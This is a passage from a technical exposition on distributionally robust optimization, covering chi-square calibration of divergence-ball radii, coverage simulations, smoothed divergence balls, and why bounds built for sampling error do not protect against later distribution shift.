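To certify an existing model, an analyst computes its losses once and then solves this problem. To choose a decision, the analyst minimises over θ, λ and η together. This joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in θ.

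### Why ρ is a chi-square quantile

Up to this point ρ could be any constant. To make the worst case a valid bound on the loss under P, its value has to come from the distribution of the sampling error. By the central limit theorem, the standardised error

√n × (E_P[ℓ] − ℓ̄)/s

has approximately a standard normal distribution when n is large. To first order, the largest and smallest expected losses over the ball are ℓ̄ ± √(ρ/n) s, and E_P[ℓ] lies between them exactly when the square of the standardised error is at most ρ. The square of a standard normal variable has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Its 95% quantile is 3.841, so ρ = 3.841 gives a two-sided interval with approximately 95% coverage.

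A certificate needs only the upper end of the interval, because it fails only if the true loss is above it. The analyst can therefore allow a 5% chance of failure on each side and use the 90% quantile, 2.706, which is 1.645 squared. In general, a one-sided bound with failure probability β uses the 1 − 2β quantile. With ρ = 3.841, the upper end would have 97.5% coverage.

There is a single degree of freedom because the bound concerns one number, the mean loss, even though a sample of 10,000 cases has 9,999 weights that can vary freely. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains this by analogy with maximum likelihood, where the degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters to be estimated. Lam's coverage experiment is consistent with this explanation.

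The calibration predates DRO. In 1988 the statistician Art Owen introduced empirical likelihood, which gives confidence intervals without assuming a particular family of distributions. The likelihood of a reweighting is the product of its weights, w₁ × w₂ × … × w_n, which is largest when the weights are equal. For a proposed mean μ, let R(μ) be the highest likelihood of any reweighting with that mean, divided by the likelihood of equal weights. Owen proved that −2 log R(μ) at the true mean converges to a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The 95% interval consists of every μ for which −2 log R(μ) is at most 3.841.

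This interval is also the range of means over a divergence ball. The condition −2 Σ log(n·w_i) ≤ ρ means that the reweighting lies within ρ/n of the sample in the divergence with f(t) = −2 log t + 2t − 2, which meets the conditions above. Empirical likelihood finds the smallest divergence at which a given mean can be reached, and keeps the mean if that divergence is at most ρ/n. The interval's endpoints are therefore the smallest and largest means in the ball, and DRO computes the largest. Duchi and colleagues extend Owen's theorem from this divergence to all smooth ones, and from means to the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve.

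An interval from a ball can't extend beyond the range of the observed losses, but the usual normal interval can. With one error in 20 cases, the two-sided normal interval for the error rate runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. The interval from a chi-square ball with the same ρ has a lower end of 0%.

The chi-square calibration assumes independent cases. Duchi and colleagues show that when each case depends on the one before, the coverage depends on the ratio of s² to a long-run variance, which also includes the correlations between cases at all distances. If positive correlation makes the long-run variance four times as large as s², the one-sided 95% bound has only about 79% coverage. The analyst then has to estimate the ratio, or split the sequence into long blocks and use the variation between the blocks' results.

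### Different papers, different scales

The value 2.706/n is correct only for an f with f″(1) = 2, and many authors use another scale. To first order, a ball of radius r adds

√( 2 r s² / f″(1) )

to the average loss. He and Lam (2021), in *Higher-Order Expansion and Bartlett Correctability of Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state the corresponding rule for the radius, which is f″(1) times the chi-square quantile, divided by 2n.

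| Divergence | f(t) | f″(1) | Radius for a one-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | 2 | 2.706/n |
| Chi-square as in Duchi and Namkoong | ½(t − 1)² | 1 | 1.353/n |
| Kullback-Leibler | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | 1.353/n |
| Empirical likelihood as in Lam | −log t + t − 1 | 1 | 1.353/n |
| Empirical likelihood as in Duchi and colleagues | −2 log t + 2t − 2 | 2 | 2.706/n |

Mixing the conventions changes the confidence level. A radius of 2.706/n in code that uses ½(t − 1)² gives a bound with 99% coverage instead of 95%. The opposite mistake, a radius of 1.353/n with (t − 1)², reduces the coverage to about 88%.

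Duchi and Namkoong write the variance penalty as √(2ρs²/n) and Duchi and colleagues write it as √(ρs²/n), although both use a ball of radius ρ/n. The scale also varies within *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, where the theory requires f″(1) = 2 but the description of the simulations gives the divergence as ½(t − 1)², for which f″(1) = 1. With that function and the paper's value of ρ, a two-sided interval would have about 99.4% coverage in large samples, but the reported coverage settles near 95%, which fits (t − 1)².

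### The bound is an ordinary confidence limit

With ρ = 2.706, the worst expected loss over the ball is, to first order,

ℓ̄ + 1.645 × s/√n

This is the upper confidence limit for a mean taught in introductory statistics courses. At this radius, searching over all reweightings within the allowed divergence of the sample amounts to adding the usual allowance for the standard error of the average loss under P.

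In the running example, s² = 0.0475 and n = 10,000. The penalty is √(2.706 × 0.0475 / 10,000) = 0.0036, and the certificate is 5.36%. The worst-case reweighting that gives this figure raises the weight of each error by 7.2% and lowers that of each correct case by 0.4%. If the team tests a million cases and again finds a 5% error rate, the certificate falls to 5.04%.

| Test cases | Errors | Chi-square | Kullback-Leibler | Empirical likelihood |
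|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 8.6% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.36% | 5.36% | 5.37% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5.04% | 5.04% | 5.04% |

The calculation doesn't use the number of measurements in a record, so the margin doesn't shrink as slowly as the Wasserstein ball built to contain P.

The small differences between the columns come from the next term of the expansion, which He and Lam derive. For a mean loss and a divergence with f″(1) = 2, it is

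− f‴(1) ρ γ / (12 n s²)

where γ is the average of (ℓ_i − ℓ̄)³, a measure of skewness. The third derivative f‴(1) is 0 for the chi-square divergence, −2 for Kullback-Leibler on this scale and −4 for empirical likelihood. Losses with a long upper tail have positive γ, so for them the last two divergences give somewhat higher bounds than the chi-square. This term shrinks like 1/n, and by 10,000 cases the choice of divergence changes the certificate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

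He and Lam also show that the coverage of a two-sided interval differs from its nominal level by an amount of order 1/n, and they give a correction to the radius that reduces this error to order n^(−3/2). The correction multiplies ρ by 1 plus a term of order 1/n. This term depends on the skewness and other moments of the losses, which the analyst has to estimate from the same sample. The corrected radius still shrinks like 1/n.

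### Bounds for a decision chosen on the same data

The central limit theorem applies to a decision fixed in advance, but DRO chooses θ̂ by minimising the bound, which favours decisions that look good on this sample by luck. Duchi and colleagues prove that if one decision is strictly the best under P, the minimised bound still has the stated coverage in large samples for the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve under P. The expected loss of θ̂ is at least that high and may be higher.

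Ties for the best decision reduce the coverage. Suppose two decisions have the same expected loss under P and their losses are independent. The DRO bound is the lower of their two bounds, which is valid only if both are, so the coverage falls from 95% to about 90% (0.95²). With many tied decisions, it can fall much further.

Two methods bound the loss of θ̂ itself. Lam enlarges the ball until the bounds hold for every decision at once. The required constant is a quantile of the largest squared standardised error over all decisions, so it exceeds the chi-square value, but the radius is still of order 1/n. Duchi and Namkoong instead add a remainder of C₂ρ/n to the certificate. The sum is an upper bound on the loss of θ̂ under P with probability at least 1 − C₁e^(−ρ), where C₁ and C₂ depend on the loss and on the set of decisions.

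### How often the bound holds in finite samples

All the coverage statements with chi-square quantiles are limits as n grows. Duchi and colleagues ran simulations to see how quickly the limits become accurate. They used three kinds of problem:

- A portfolio problem divides an investment among 20 assets with normally distributed returns.
- A newsvendor problem sets stock levels for 20 items, with a cost for each unit of excess or unmet demand.
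- The third problem estimates conditional value-at-risk, the average of a given share of the worst outcomes. The outcomes came from a mixture of normal distributions or from one of two mixtures with heavy tails. In the heaviest, the probability of a deviation larger than t falls like t^(−3).

For each sample size, they drew 1,250 independent samples and computed a two-sided interval from the chi-square ball with ρ = 3.841. They counted how often the interval contained the lowest achievable expected loss, and did the same for ordinary normal intervals. With 1,250 runs, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

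| Sample size | Newsvendor, ball | Newsvendor, normal | Heaviest tails, ball | Heaviest tails, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.1% | 91.4% | 29.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 77.7% | 85.6% | 46.3% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92.8% | 94.3% | 53.1% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 94.9% | 66.9% | 94.7% |
| 100,000 | not run | not run | 94.2% | 94.3% |

In the newsvendor problem, coverage is close to the nominal 95% once there are a few thousand cases. With the heaviest tails, one interval in three still misses the true value at 10,000 cases, and coverage reaches 94.2% only at 100,000. The other problems are less extreme. Coverage of the portfolio intervals is 75.2% at n = 20 and 95.3% at n = 1,000, and coverage for conditional value-at-risk with normal mixtures starts at 91.8%.

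Even the heaviest tails have finite variance, which is all the expansion requires, so the theory guarantees 95% coverage in the limit but gives no rate of convergence. Their third moment is infinite, so He and Lam's correction, which depends on skewness, does not help in that case. The normal intervals agree with the ball to first order, but they do much better at small n in both problems.

For conditional value-at-risk, Duchi and colleagues attribute the low coverage to remaining optimism. Minimising over decisions makes the estimated loss too low, and the ball doesn't add enough to offset this. The number of things to optimise probably matters too, since Lam found about 92% coverage at n = 20 for a single item with a fixed order quantity.

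A divergence ball also cannot account for losses missing from the sample. In the running example, this alone can make the bound fail for P, even without any optimisation. Suppose the team tests only 20 cases. With a true error rate of 5%, the probability that none is an error is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Every reweighting of 20 correct cases has an error rate of zero, so the certificate is then 0% at any radius. A single error is enough to bring the bound above 5%, so the nominal 95% bound has 64% coverage. With 100 cases, the bound fails whenever there are two errors or fewer, so coverage is 88%. With 10,000 cases, coverage is about 94%.

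## Valid bounds from balls that exclude the training distribution

The chi-square certificate of 5.36% in the running example bounds the error rate under P with about 95% confidence, even though the ball that produced it usually does not contain P, and never does if a case is a full record with continuous measurements. Validity (the expected loss under P is no higher than the certificate) therefore does not require containment (P is in the ball).

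If the ball contains P, the certificate is valid for any loss, and the proof for Wasserstein balls relies on this. But the certificate can also be valid when the ball excludes P, because it is enough for one distribution in the ball to have an expected loss at least as high as P's.

### The zero-coverage objection

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say that a good ambiguity set should contain the distribution behind the data with high confidence, and they object that Kullback-Leibler balls around P̂n typically don't. These balls contain only reweightings of the observed cases, so they never contain a P that has a density. The same is true of chi-square balls. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that an f-divergence ball around P̂n contains either no continuous distribution or every distribution. Under total variation, the ball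 changes from containing none to containing all at a radius of 1, the largest value total variation can take.

The certificate can be valid even though the ball excludes P. Suppose the true error rate were 5.2% and the team still counted 500 errors in 10,000 cases. Counting each error 4% more and each correct case about 0.2% less gives a reweighting with the same 5.2% error rate. Its chi-square divergence is 0.00008, well inside the radius of 0.00027. This reweighting may differ greatly from P in other respects, but because it is in the ball, the certificate is at least 5.2%. The bound fails only if the true error rate is above 5.36%.

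Lam argues that, in general, a ball does not need to cover P to give a valid bound. The balls Lam recommends have low or zero coverage, and their guarantee comes from empirical likelihood instead.

### Lam's calibration experiment

Lam tested the two ways of sizing a ball on a newsvendor who orders 30 units. Demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 20, cut off at 50 and rounded up to one of k equally spaced values. Because demand can take only k values, a divergence ball can contain P, which allows a direct comparison.

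For each k, Lam drew 1,000 samples of 30 demands and computed the smallest and largest expected loss over the ball. Lam then counted how often the interval between them contained the true expected loss. The nominal level was 95%. The radius was q/(2n), in the divergence with f(t) = −log t + t − 1, for two choices of q:

- For the containment ball, q is the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This ball contains P in about 95% of large samples.
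- For the smaller ball, q is the quantile with one degree of freedom, 3.841.

| Demand values (k) | Interval covers true loss, containment ball | Interval covers true loss, smaller ball | Smaller ball contains P, large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 94.1% | 57% |
| 10 | 100% | 94.4% | 8% |
| 15 | 100% | 95.4% | 0.4% |

The last column comes from chi-square theory, not from the simulation. At k = 15, the smaller ball almost never contains P, but its interval still has the intended coverage. The usual normal interval also covers the true value about 95% of the time for every k.

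The containment ball is too large because it allows for errors in the whole distribution. With k possible values there are k − 1 proportions to estimate, since the last follows from the others, and P lies in the ball only if the sample is jointly close to P in all of them. The expected loss is a single weighted sum of the proportions, so a bound on it need not allow for errors that leave the sum unchanged.

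The containment ball gives wider intervals. To first order, an interval extends √q standard errors to each side of the average loss, where √q is 1.96 with one degree of freedom, 3.08 for the containment ball at k = 5 and 4.87 at k = 15. A normal variable lies within 3.08 standard deviations of its mean 99.8% of the time, so the coverage of 99.6% is about what one would expect. Describing demand more finely makes the containment ball larger, even though the newsvendor's expected loss is no harder to estimate.

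Lam also tested the smaller ball on continuous exponential demand, where the ball cannot contain P in any sample. The interval covered the true value in 92.8% of runs at n = 30 and 94.5% at n = 50.

### One loss or many

A ball that contains the true distribution gives valid bounds for every loss at once, whereas the ball with one degree of freedom is calibrated for a single loss chosen before looking at the data. Lam tests both by requiring the intervals for 20 order quantities to be correct simultaneously, with k = 5 and between 20 and 80 observations. With one degree of freedom, all 20 intervals are correct in only about 86% of runs, compared with about 99% for the containment ball. A radius calibrated to the largest error across order quantities gives between 94% and 95%.

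So the right size lies between the two. The losses of neighbouring order quantities are strongly correlated, so 20 of them amount to far fewer than 20 separate estimates. The effective number depends on the family of losses and has to be worked out for each family. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, study only sets with containment so that their analysis can ignore the loss.

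### Smoothed divergence balls

Liu and colleagues want a stronger guarantee than 95% coverage in large samples. They require the probability of an invalid certificate to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), up to factors that matter less as n grows. This must hold for every P and for all decisions simultaneously.

A ball of reweightings cannot achieve this even for one decision, because its certificate is 0% whenever the sample contains no errors. When errors are rarer under P, the probability of such a sample falls more slowly as n grows. So for any rate r, the failure probability falls more slowly than e^(−rn) under some P.

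One remedy is to let distributions in the ball put some probability on unobserved values. With the divergence KL(P̂n, R), where the sample is the first argument, a ball of radius r lets a distribution put up to 1 − e^(−r) of its probability anywhere. For a sample of 10,000 with no errors and r = log(20)/n, the certificate is 0.03%, which is exactly the standard 95% upper limit on the error rate for such a sample. This works because the loss cannot exceed 1. If the loss has no upper limit, the certificate is infinite at every positive radius, as Chan and colleagues observe.

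The larger ball still excludes every continuous P, because each distribution in the ball puts at least e^(−r) of its probability on the observed values. Even so, the certificate has the required rate if the decision is fixed in advance and the loss is continuous on a bounded range of cases. It can fail completely if the decision is chosen using the data. Liu and colleagues construct a continuous loss for which the selected decision's certificate is too low with probability 1 at any radius below log 2.

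A simpler family of losses shows how this can happen. Let Z be uniform between −1 and 1, let the decision be a whole number m, and let the loss be ½(1 + sin(mZ)). The expected loss is exactly ½ for every m. But the loss oscillates faster as m grows, and with probability 1 some m makes it close to 0 at all n observed cases. The certificate for that m is barely above 1 − e^(−r), so when r is below log 2 it can be less than the true expected loss of ½. DRO minimises the certificate, so it favours these decisions.

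Liu and colleagues repair this by combining the divergence with a small movement of the data. A candidate R belongs to their smoothed ball if there is some distribution S with

W(P̂n, S) ≤ ε and KL(S, R) ≤ r

Under the first condition, S can spread each observed case over a small neighbourhood and so have a density. A continuous P can then have a small divergence from S, and for any ε > 0 the probability that the ball contains P tends to 1 exponentially fast. When the ball contains P, the guarantee covers all decisions, however complex the losses are.

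They give an explicit bound for a version in which all but a share ε of the probability moves by at most ε. For every n,

Prob( the certificate is too low for some decision ) ≤ (8/ε)^C × e^(−rn)

where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the space of possible cases. Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives

r = ( C log(8/ε) + log(1/β) ) / n

The radius shrinks like 1/n, as it did for the ball of reweightings, but the constant can be very large. If cases lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, then C = 10 and the radius for 95% confidence is 46.8/n. The one-sided radius from the central limit theorem is 1.353/n, so the margin is roughly six times as wide, before counting the effect of smoothing. On the ten-dimensional cube with the same ε, C is at least 4 trillion. The formula then requires about 18 trillion cases to bring r down to 1, and a ball of that radius still allows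 63% of the probability to be moved anywhere. Smoothing replaces the condition on the losses with a condition on the space of cases, and the radius again depends on the dimension, through C.

A variant by Ziv Goldfeld and co-authors, which Liu and colleagues also discuss, adds normal noise with standard deviation ε to both distributions before comparing them. The resulting ball contains P with probability at least

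1 − exp(diameter²/ε²)/(rn)

where the diameter is the largest distance between two possible cases. On the ten-dimensional cube, the squared diameter is 10, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

It is also not obvious how to choose ε. Liu and colleagues prove that the certificate falls towards the unsmoothed one as ε goes to zero, and that in this limit no certificate can be lower if it has the same guarantee and varies with the data in a mildly regular way. They also warn that the result may be very sensitive to ε when the family of losses is complex. With the sine losses, for example, however small ε is, every case can move to a nearby peak once m is large enough, and the certificate rises from about 1 − e^(−r) to 1. That bound is valid but uninformative, because the loss is always at most 1.

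Much of this theory keeps r fixed as n grows. More data then increase the confidence instead of reducing the margin. That confidence is still about the loss under P, so a fixed r is not a shift radius.

### Reading the ball

The confidence statement concerns only P, so an ambiguity ball that excludes P cannot be read as a list of the distributions against which the decision is protected.

The list is also not unique. In the running example, three very different sets give the same certificate of 5.36%:

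- the chi-square ball
- the single worst reweighting in that ball
- every distribution, on any values at all, with an error rate of at most 5.36%

With continuous records, the first two sets never contain P, while the last contains it in about 95% of samples. The certificate has the same confidence level in all three cases because that level describes how often the bound holds, not how often the set contains P.

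*Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (2023) uses this freedom for problems with finitely many outcomes. It starts from a total variation ball that contains P with the required confidence. It then replaces the ball with the set of all distributions under which a reference decision costs no more than its worst case over the ball. The new set contains the ball, so it has at least as much coverage, and the worst-case cost of the reference decision stays the same. The analyst can use any extra coverage to lower the bound at the same confidence level.

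*Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for sequential decisions with uncertain transition probabilities. It argues that a set built to contain the true model is needlessly large, because the set only has to give a correct bound for the value function that the algorithm computes.

Another option is to use a distance that compares distributions only by the losses in the decision problem. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) builds its balls this way. It proves a bound for each fixed decision and uses a fine grid to extend the bound to all decisions, which shows that P lies in the ball with high probability. The extension increases the radius by only logarithmic factors in n, so the radius avoids the slow rate of a Wasserstein containment ball. But P belongs to such a ball because its expected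 losses are close to the sample averages, so a distribution that differs greatly from the data can also belong if the differences do not affect those losses.

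## Why a bound for sampling error does not cover later change

A certificate with a sampling radius has a confidence level, and it is also a worst case over many distributions. It is tempting to combine the two into a guarantee for deployment:

1. With confidence 1 − β, the certificate bounds the expected loss under P.
2. The certificate is the highest expected loss of any distribution in the ball.
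3. The deployment distribution Q is in the ball.
4. Therefore the certificate bounds the expected loss in deployment.

If Q is in the ball, the bound holds by step 2 alone. But the derivation of a sampling radius gives no reason to believe that Q is in the ball.

The confidence statement about P can't establish that Q is in the ball. If Q is in the ball, the bound holds for Q, whatever the value of β and whether or not the ball contains P.

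### Where the claim about Q comes from

For a Wasserstein ball with a containment radius, a theorem guarantees that the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β. Common vocabulary makes it easy to mistake this for a guarantee about Q. Blanchet and colleagues note that in discussions of overfitting, people usually take the "out-of-sample environment" to be P. In their own discussion of shift, the same phrase means an environment that differs from P. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) similarly describes the certificate as an upper confidence bound on "out-of-sample cost" if the ball contains P with probability 1 − β. It examines distribution shift separately, with stress tests.

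Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show what happens when someone makes the substitution openly. They bound the probability that the DRO decision is worse than the best decision under P by more than some amount ε. The bound is a sum of two probabilities:

- the probability that the ball does not contain P
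- the probability, given that the ball contains P, that the worst case for the best decision exceeds its true expected loss by more than ε

To cover a shift, Zeng and Lam replace P with Q throughout the proof, which otherwise stays the same. The first term is now the probability that the ball does not contain Q. A concentration inequality makes the corresponding term for P small, because the sample comes from P, but no such inequality applies to Q. They instead make the term small by adding the distance between P and Q to the radius, so the analyst has to supply the size of the shift.

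With radii of order 1/√n, the claim about Q has even less support, because the ball often excludes P itself. A radius chosen by rule of thumb has the same weakness, since it does not guarantee that the ball contains P with high probability, as *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out.

The worst-case loss over a divergence ball of radius ρ around P bounds the loss under Q if Q is within ρ of P, as Zhou and Liu (2026) write in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*. They hold ρ fixed and describe it as a setting for the amount of shift. Since P is unknown, they minimise the worst case around P̂n instead and bound the resulting error. That error falls as n grows, but more data do not show that Q is within ρ of P.

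A certificate may also happen to hold for a Q outside the ball. If rare cases became rarer in the running example, the error rate would fall, and any bound valid under P would still hold. The sampling argument can't be used to predict which way the mix will change.

### The shift in the running example

Suppose the team's 10,000 test cases match P exactly. There are 9,000 common cases with 270 errors and 1,000 rare cases with 230 errors. In deployment, each rare case counts double and each common case counts eight-ninths as much, so the chi-square divergence of Q is

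0.1 × (2 − 1)² + 0.9 × (8/9 − 1)² = 0.111

The sampling radius is 2.706/10,000 = 0.00027. Q's divergence is about 411 times as large, so Q is far outside the ball, and its error rate of 7% exceeds the certificate of 5.36%. The choice of divergence makes little difference. Under Kullback-Leibler divergence, Q is at 0.044 and the radius is 0.000135, a ratio of 328.

A different sample from P would almost certainly not have helped. The certificate reaches 7% only if the team finds at least 660 errors in 10,000 cases, which happens in fewer than one in a billion samples from P. So the procedure covers the error rate under P about 95% of the time but almost never covers the error rate in deployment.

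Standard errors explain why the ball is so small compared with the shift. The share of rare cases in a sample of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the doubled share of 20% is about 33.3 standard errors from 10%. The square of this distance, about 1,111, is n times the divergence of Q. The sampling radius allows for only 1.645 standard errors, so the ball covers distributions that could plausibly have produced the sample and excludes Q. The data are overwhelming evidence that they did not come from Q, but future data could still follow Q.

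The certificate first reaches 7% at a radius of 0.02²/0.0475 = 0.0084. Q is outside this ball too, since its divergence is 13 times the radius. The worst reweighting in the ball reaches 7% by adding 40% to the weight of the errors alone. Q doubles the weight of every rare case, including the 770 that the classifier got right, so its divergence is much larger for the same error rate.

The sampling radius is at least 0.0084 only if n is at most 321. The table shows the effect of n when 5% of the test cases are errors. The last column gives the largest share of rare cases for which the certificate would still hold, given that the error rate is 3% plus 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point of rare cases.

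| Test cases | Sampling radius | Divergence of Q as a multiple of the radius | Certificate | Largest share of rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.8 | 13.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.027 | 4.1 | 8.6% | 28% |
| 320 | 0.0085 | 13 | 7.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 41 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.00027 | 411 | 5.36% | 11.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000027 | 41,000 | 5.04% | 10.2% |

More data tighten the bound, which leaves less room for shift. A team that tested only 320 cases would have reported a bound that happens to hold in deployment. With a million cases, it would have estimated the error rate under P much more accurately, but its certificate would fail if the share of rare cases rose from 10% to 10.3%.

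### DRO as a hedge against a changed environment

Blanchet and colleagues present DRO as a hedge against an environment that changes after the decision. This is a fair description, since the formula permits a ball large enough to contain Q. But the inference can't be defended by saying that robustness to change is the whole purpose of DRO, because not every rule for choosing the radius produces such a ball. For example, DRO with a radius of zero is the same as ERM.

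The same review considers it natural to let the radius go to zero when the purpose is to protect against overfitting. When the purpose is to protect against an unknown shift, the radius may also depend on the decision maker's attitude to risk, and choosing it is "not purely a statistical problem". The review's guarantee that makes the worst case a certificate bounds the loss under P.

The radius also determines which decision DRO approaches as data accumulate. Under regularity conditions that Blanchet and colleagues summarise, DRO converges to the best decision under P, as ERM does, if the radius shrinks to zero. With a divergence radius of order 1/n, DRO adds a bias of order 1/√n and leaves the limiting variance unchanged. Given enough data, the two methods therefore give nearly the same decision, with nearly the same loss under any fixed Q if that loss is continuous in θ. If the radius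 stays fixed, DRO instead converges to the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over a ball around P.

The two delivery routes from earlier, with average delays of 2.2 and 2 hours and standard deviations of 1 and 4 hours, show how the caution wears off. With the sampling radius 2.706/n, DRO picks the steadier route as long as

2.2 + 1.645 × 1/√n < 2 + 1.645 × 4/√n

This holds up to n = 608. With more deliveries and the same averages and standard deviations, DRO picks the route with the lower average, as ERM does. The extra deliveries settle which route was faster on average in the past, but they don't make next year's traffic more predictable.

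Some methods apply this schedule continuously. *Fast Online Distributionally Robust Optimization via Data Compression* (2025) recomputes the decision as observations arrive and reduces the radius using the concentration theorem of Fournier and Guillin. It describes the reduction as safe because confidence in the empirical distribution grows. This is correct for the guarantee it proves, where the probability is taken over datasets drawn from P. However, the radius shrinks on the same schedule even if the environment changes.

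### Shifts that fit inside the sampling margin

A sampling bound does cover some shift. In the running example, the certificate at 10,000 cases holds until the share of rare cases exceeds 11.8%. An analysis of a related method, robust satisficing, makes a similar general claim.

Robust satisficing starts from a loss τ that the user is willing to accept, instead of a radius. It looks for the decision θ and the smallest number k for which

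E_R[ℓ(θ, Z)] ≤ τ + k W(R, P̂n) for every distribution R

There is no ball, so no distribution is excluded, but the bound gets weaker as R moves away from the data. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, set τ at 1 + ε times the lowest average loss on the sample. For light-tailed P and losses whose slope is at most L, they show that with probability at least 1 − β,

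E_Q[ℓ(θ̂, Z)] ≤ τ + k r_n + k W(P, Q)

where r_n is the Wasserstein containment radius derived earlier. They also bound how much worse θ̂ is in deployment than the best decision for Q. That bound is ε times the lowest achievable loss under Q, plus

(2 + ε) L r_n + (2 + ε) L W(P, Q)

The effect of the shift appears as a separate term, and the sampling argument does nothing to reduce it.

They then observe that if the shift is of order n^(−min(1/d, 1/2)), the same order as r_n, the second term merges into the first. They conclude that the method can accommodate a shift of that size and still perform comparably to the case without shift. "Comparably" refers to the rate, since a shift equal to r_n doubles the sum of the two terms but does not change how fast it shrinks as n grows.

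The tolerated shift therefore has to shrink along with r_n as data accumulate. It shrinks more slowly in high dimensions, which Li, Xu and Zhan present as compensation for the slow decay of r_n. But a real change in the world doesn't become smaller because an analyst collected more cases beforehand. For any fixed distance between P and Q, the shift term stays constant and eventually dominates. Li, Xu and Zhan accordingly conclude that if the distribution shifts, the DRO radius has to be large enough for the ball to contain the new distribution.

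### Large radii in high dimensions

In high dimensions, a Wasserstein ball that contains P has a large radius, at least 0.17 for 10,000 cases on the ten-dimensional cube. Such a ball still may not contain next year's distribution, even if that distribution differs from P by only 0.05.

The triangle inequality shows what radius would guarantee this. If W(P, P̂n) ≤ r_n and W(P, Q) ≤ δ, then

W(Q, P̂n) ≤ W(Q, P) + W(P, P̂n) ≤ δ + r_n

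If the ball of radius r_n contains P, then the ball of radius r_n + δ with the same center contains every distribution within δ of P. The ball of radius r_n is not guaranteed to contain them all, even if δ is much smaller than r_n, because sampling error may already put P at distance r_n from the center.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose that under P, half of a courier's deliveries are at 1 km and half at 3 km, and that the loss is the distance driven. With a sample of 100 deliveries, a ball of radius 0.2 km around the sample distribution contains P whenever the sample has between 40 and 60 of the 1 km trips, which happens in about 96% of samples. A sample with 60 of these short trips has an average of 1.8 km and is exactly 0.2 km from P, so P is on the edge of the ball. The certificate is then 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 km, which equals the expected distance under P.

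Next year every delivery is 0.05 km longer. The shift is only a quarter of the radius, but the sample already understated delivery distances, so the shift adds to the sampling error. The distance from P̂n to Q is 0.25 km, so Q is outside the ball, and the expected loss under Q, 2.05 km, exceeds the certificate.

With a radius of 0.2 km, the certificate is at least as high as the expected distance under P in about 98% of repeated samples. If every delivery becomes 0.2 km longer, the certificate is at least as high as the new expected distance in 54% of samples. Increasing the radius to 0.4 km, which is r_n + δ, brings this share back to 98%.

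Zeng and Lam use the same sum as their radius under shift, both for the Wasserstein distance and for maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages over a family of smooth functions. The sampling term for maximum mean discrepancy shrinks at the rate 1/√n in every dimension. For both distances, the sampling term goes to zero as n grows, but the distance between P and Q does not change.

The defence is partly right for a single decision fixed in advance. On the ten-dimensional cube, Gao's bound implies that, with 95% confidence, the expected loss under P is at most 0.077L above the sample average. A shift of δ raises the expected loss by at most Lδ. So if a containment ball adds 0.17L to the sample average, the certificate still holds for any shift up to about 0.09.

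For a decision chosen from a very rich set, the sampling error can take up the whole radius and leave no slack to cover a later shift. Any slack depends on the dimension and the sample size n, so it is the same size whether the coming shift is 0.01 or 1. An analyst who wants protection against a shift of 0.05 would do better to say so and add 0.05 to the radius.

### Radii chosen by cross-validation

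When analysts choose the radius by cross-validation, good performance on the held-out data can look like evidence about new conditions.

With a random split, however, the held-out cases come from P. In the running example, about 10% of the cases in each of the five folds are rare, whereas 20% are rare in the data the classifier will be used on. If a larger radius would improve performance under Q but slightly worsen it under P, the cross-validation score would reflect only the decline under P.

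An experiment in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) shows how thoroughly the usual criteria refer to P. For sample sizes from 10 to 10,000, it compares three radii over 100 trials each:

- the radius that five-fold cross-validation selects
- the radius with the lowest loss on a test sample
- the smallest radius whose certificate is at least the test loss in 95% of trials

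The test sample has 10,000 cases and is used to approximate expectations under P, the distribution that generated the training data. This is the right design for studying sampling error. But the radius that is best on the test sample is best for P, so even a cross-validation procedure that always found it would provide no information about the deployment distribution Q.

Splitting the data by period or location allows the held-out cases to differ from the training cases in the way that future cases might.

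### Evidence that people make the mistake

The mistake is possible because much of DRO theory concerns radii that go to zero. Li, Mao and colleagues write that most existing generalisation bounds, with some exceptions they list, require a vanishing radius. In their view, this makes DRO "a tool for mitigating overfitting, rather than a methodology for handling distribution shifts" of any substantial size. They criticise what the theorems cover and do not accuse anyone of misreading them.

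Clear cases of the full mistake are hard to find in papers from 2025 and 2026. Robust preference training of language models is a natural place to look, because its main motivation is shift. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or a scoring model has marked one response as better. Later users may have different preferences or write different prompts, and several groups have proposed distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) as protection.

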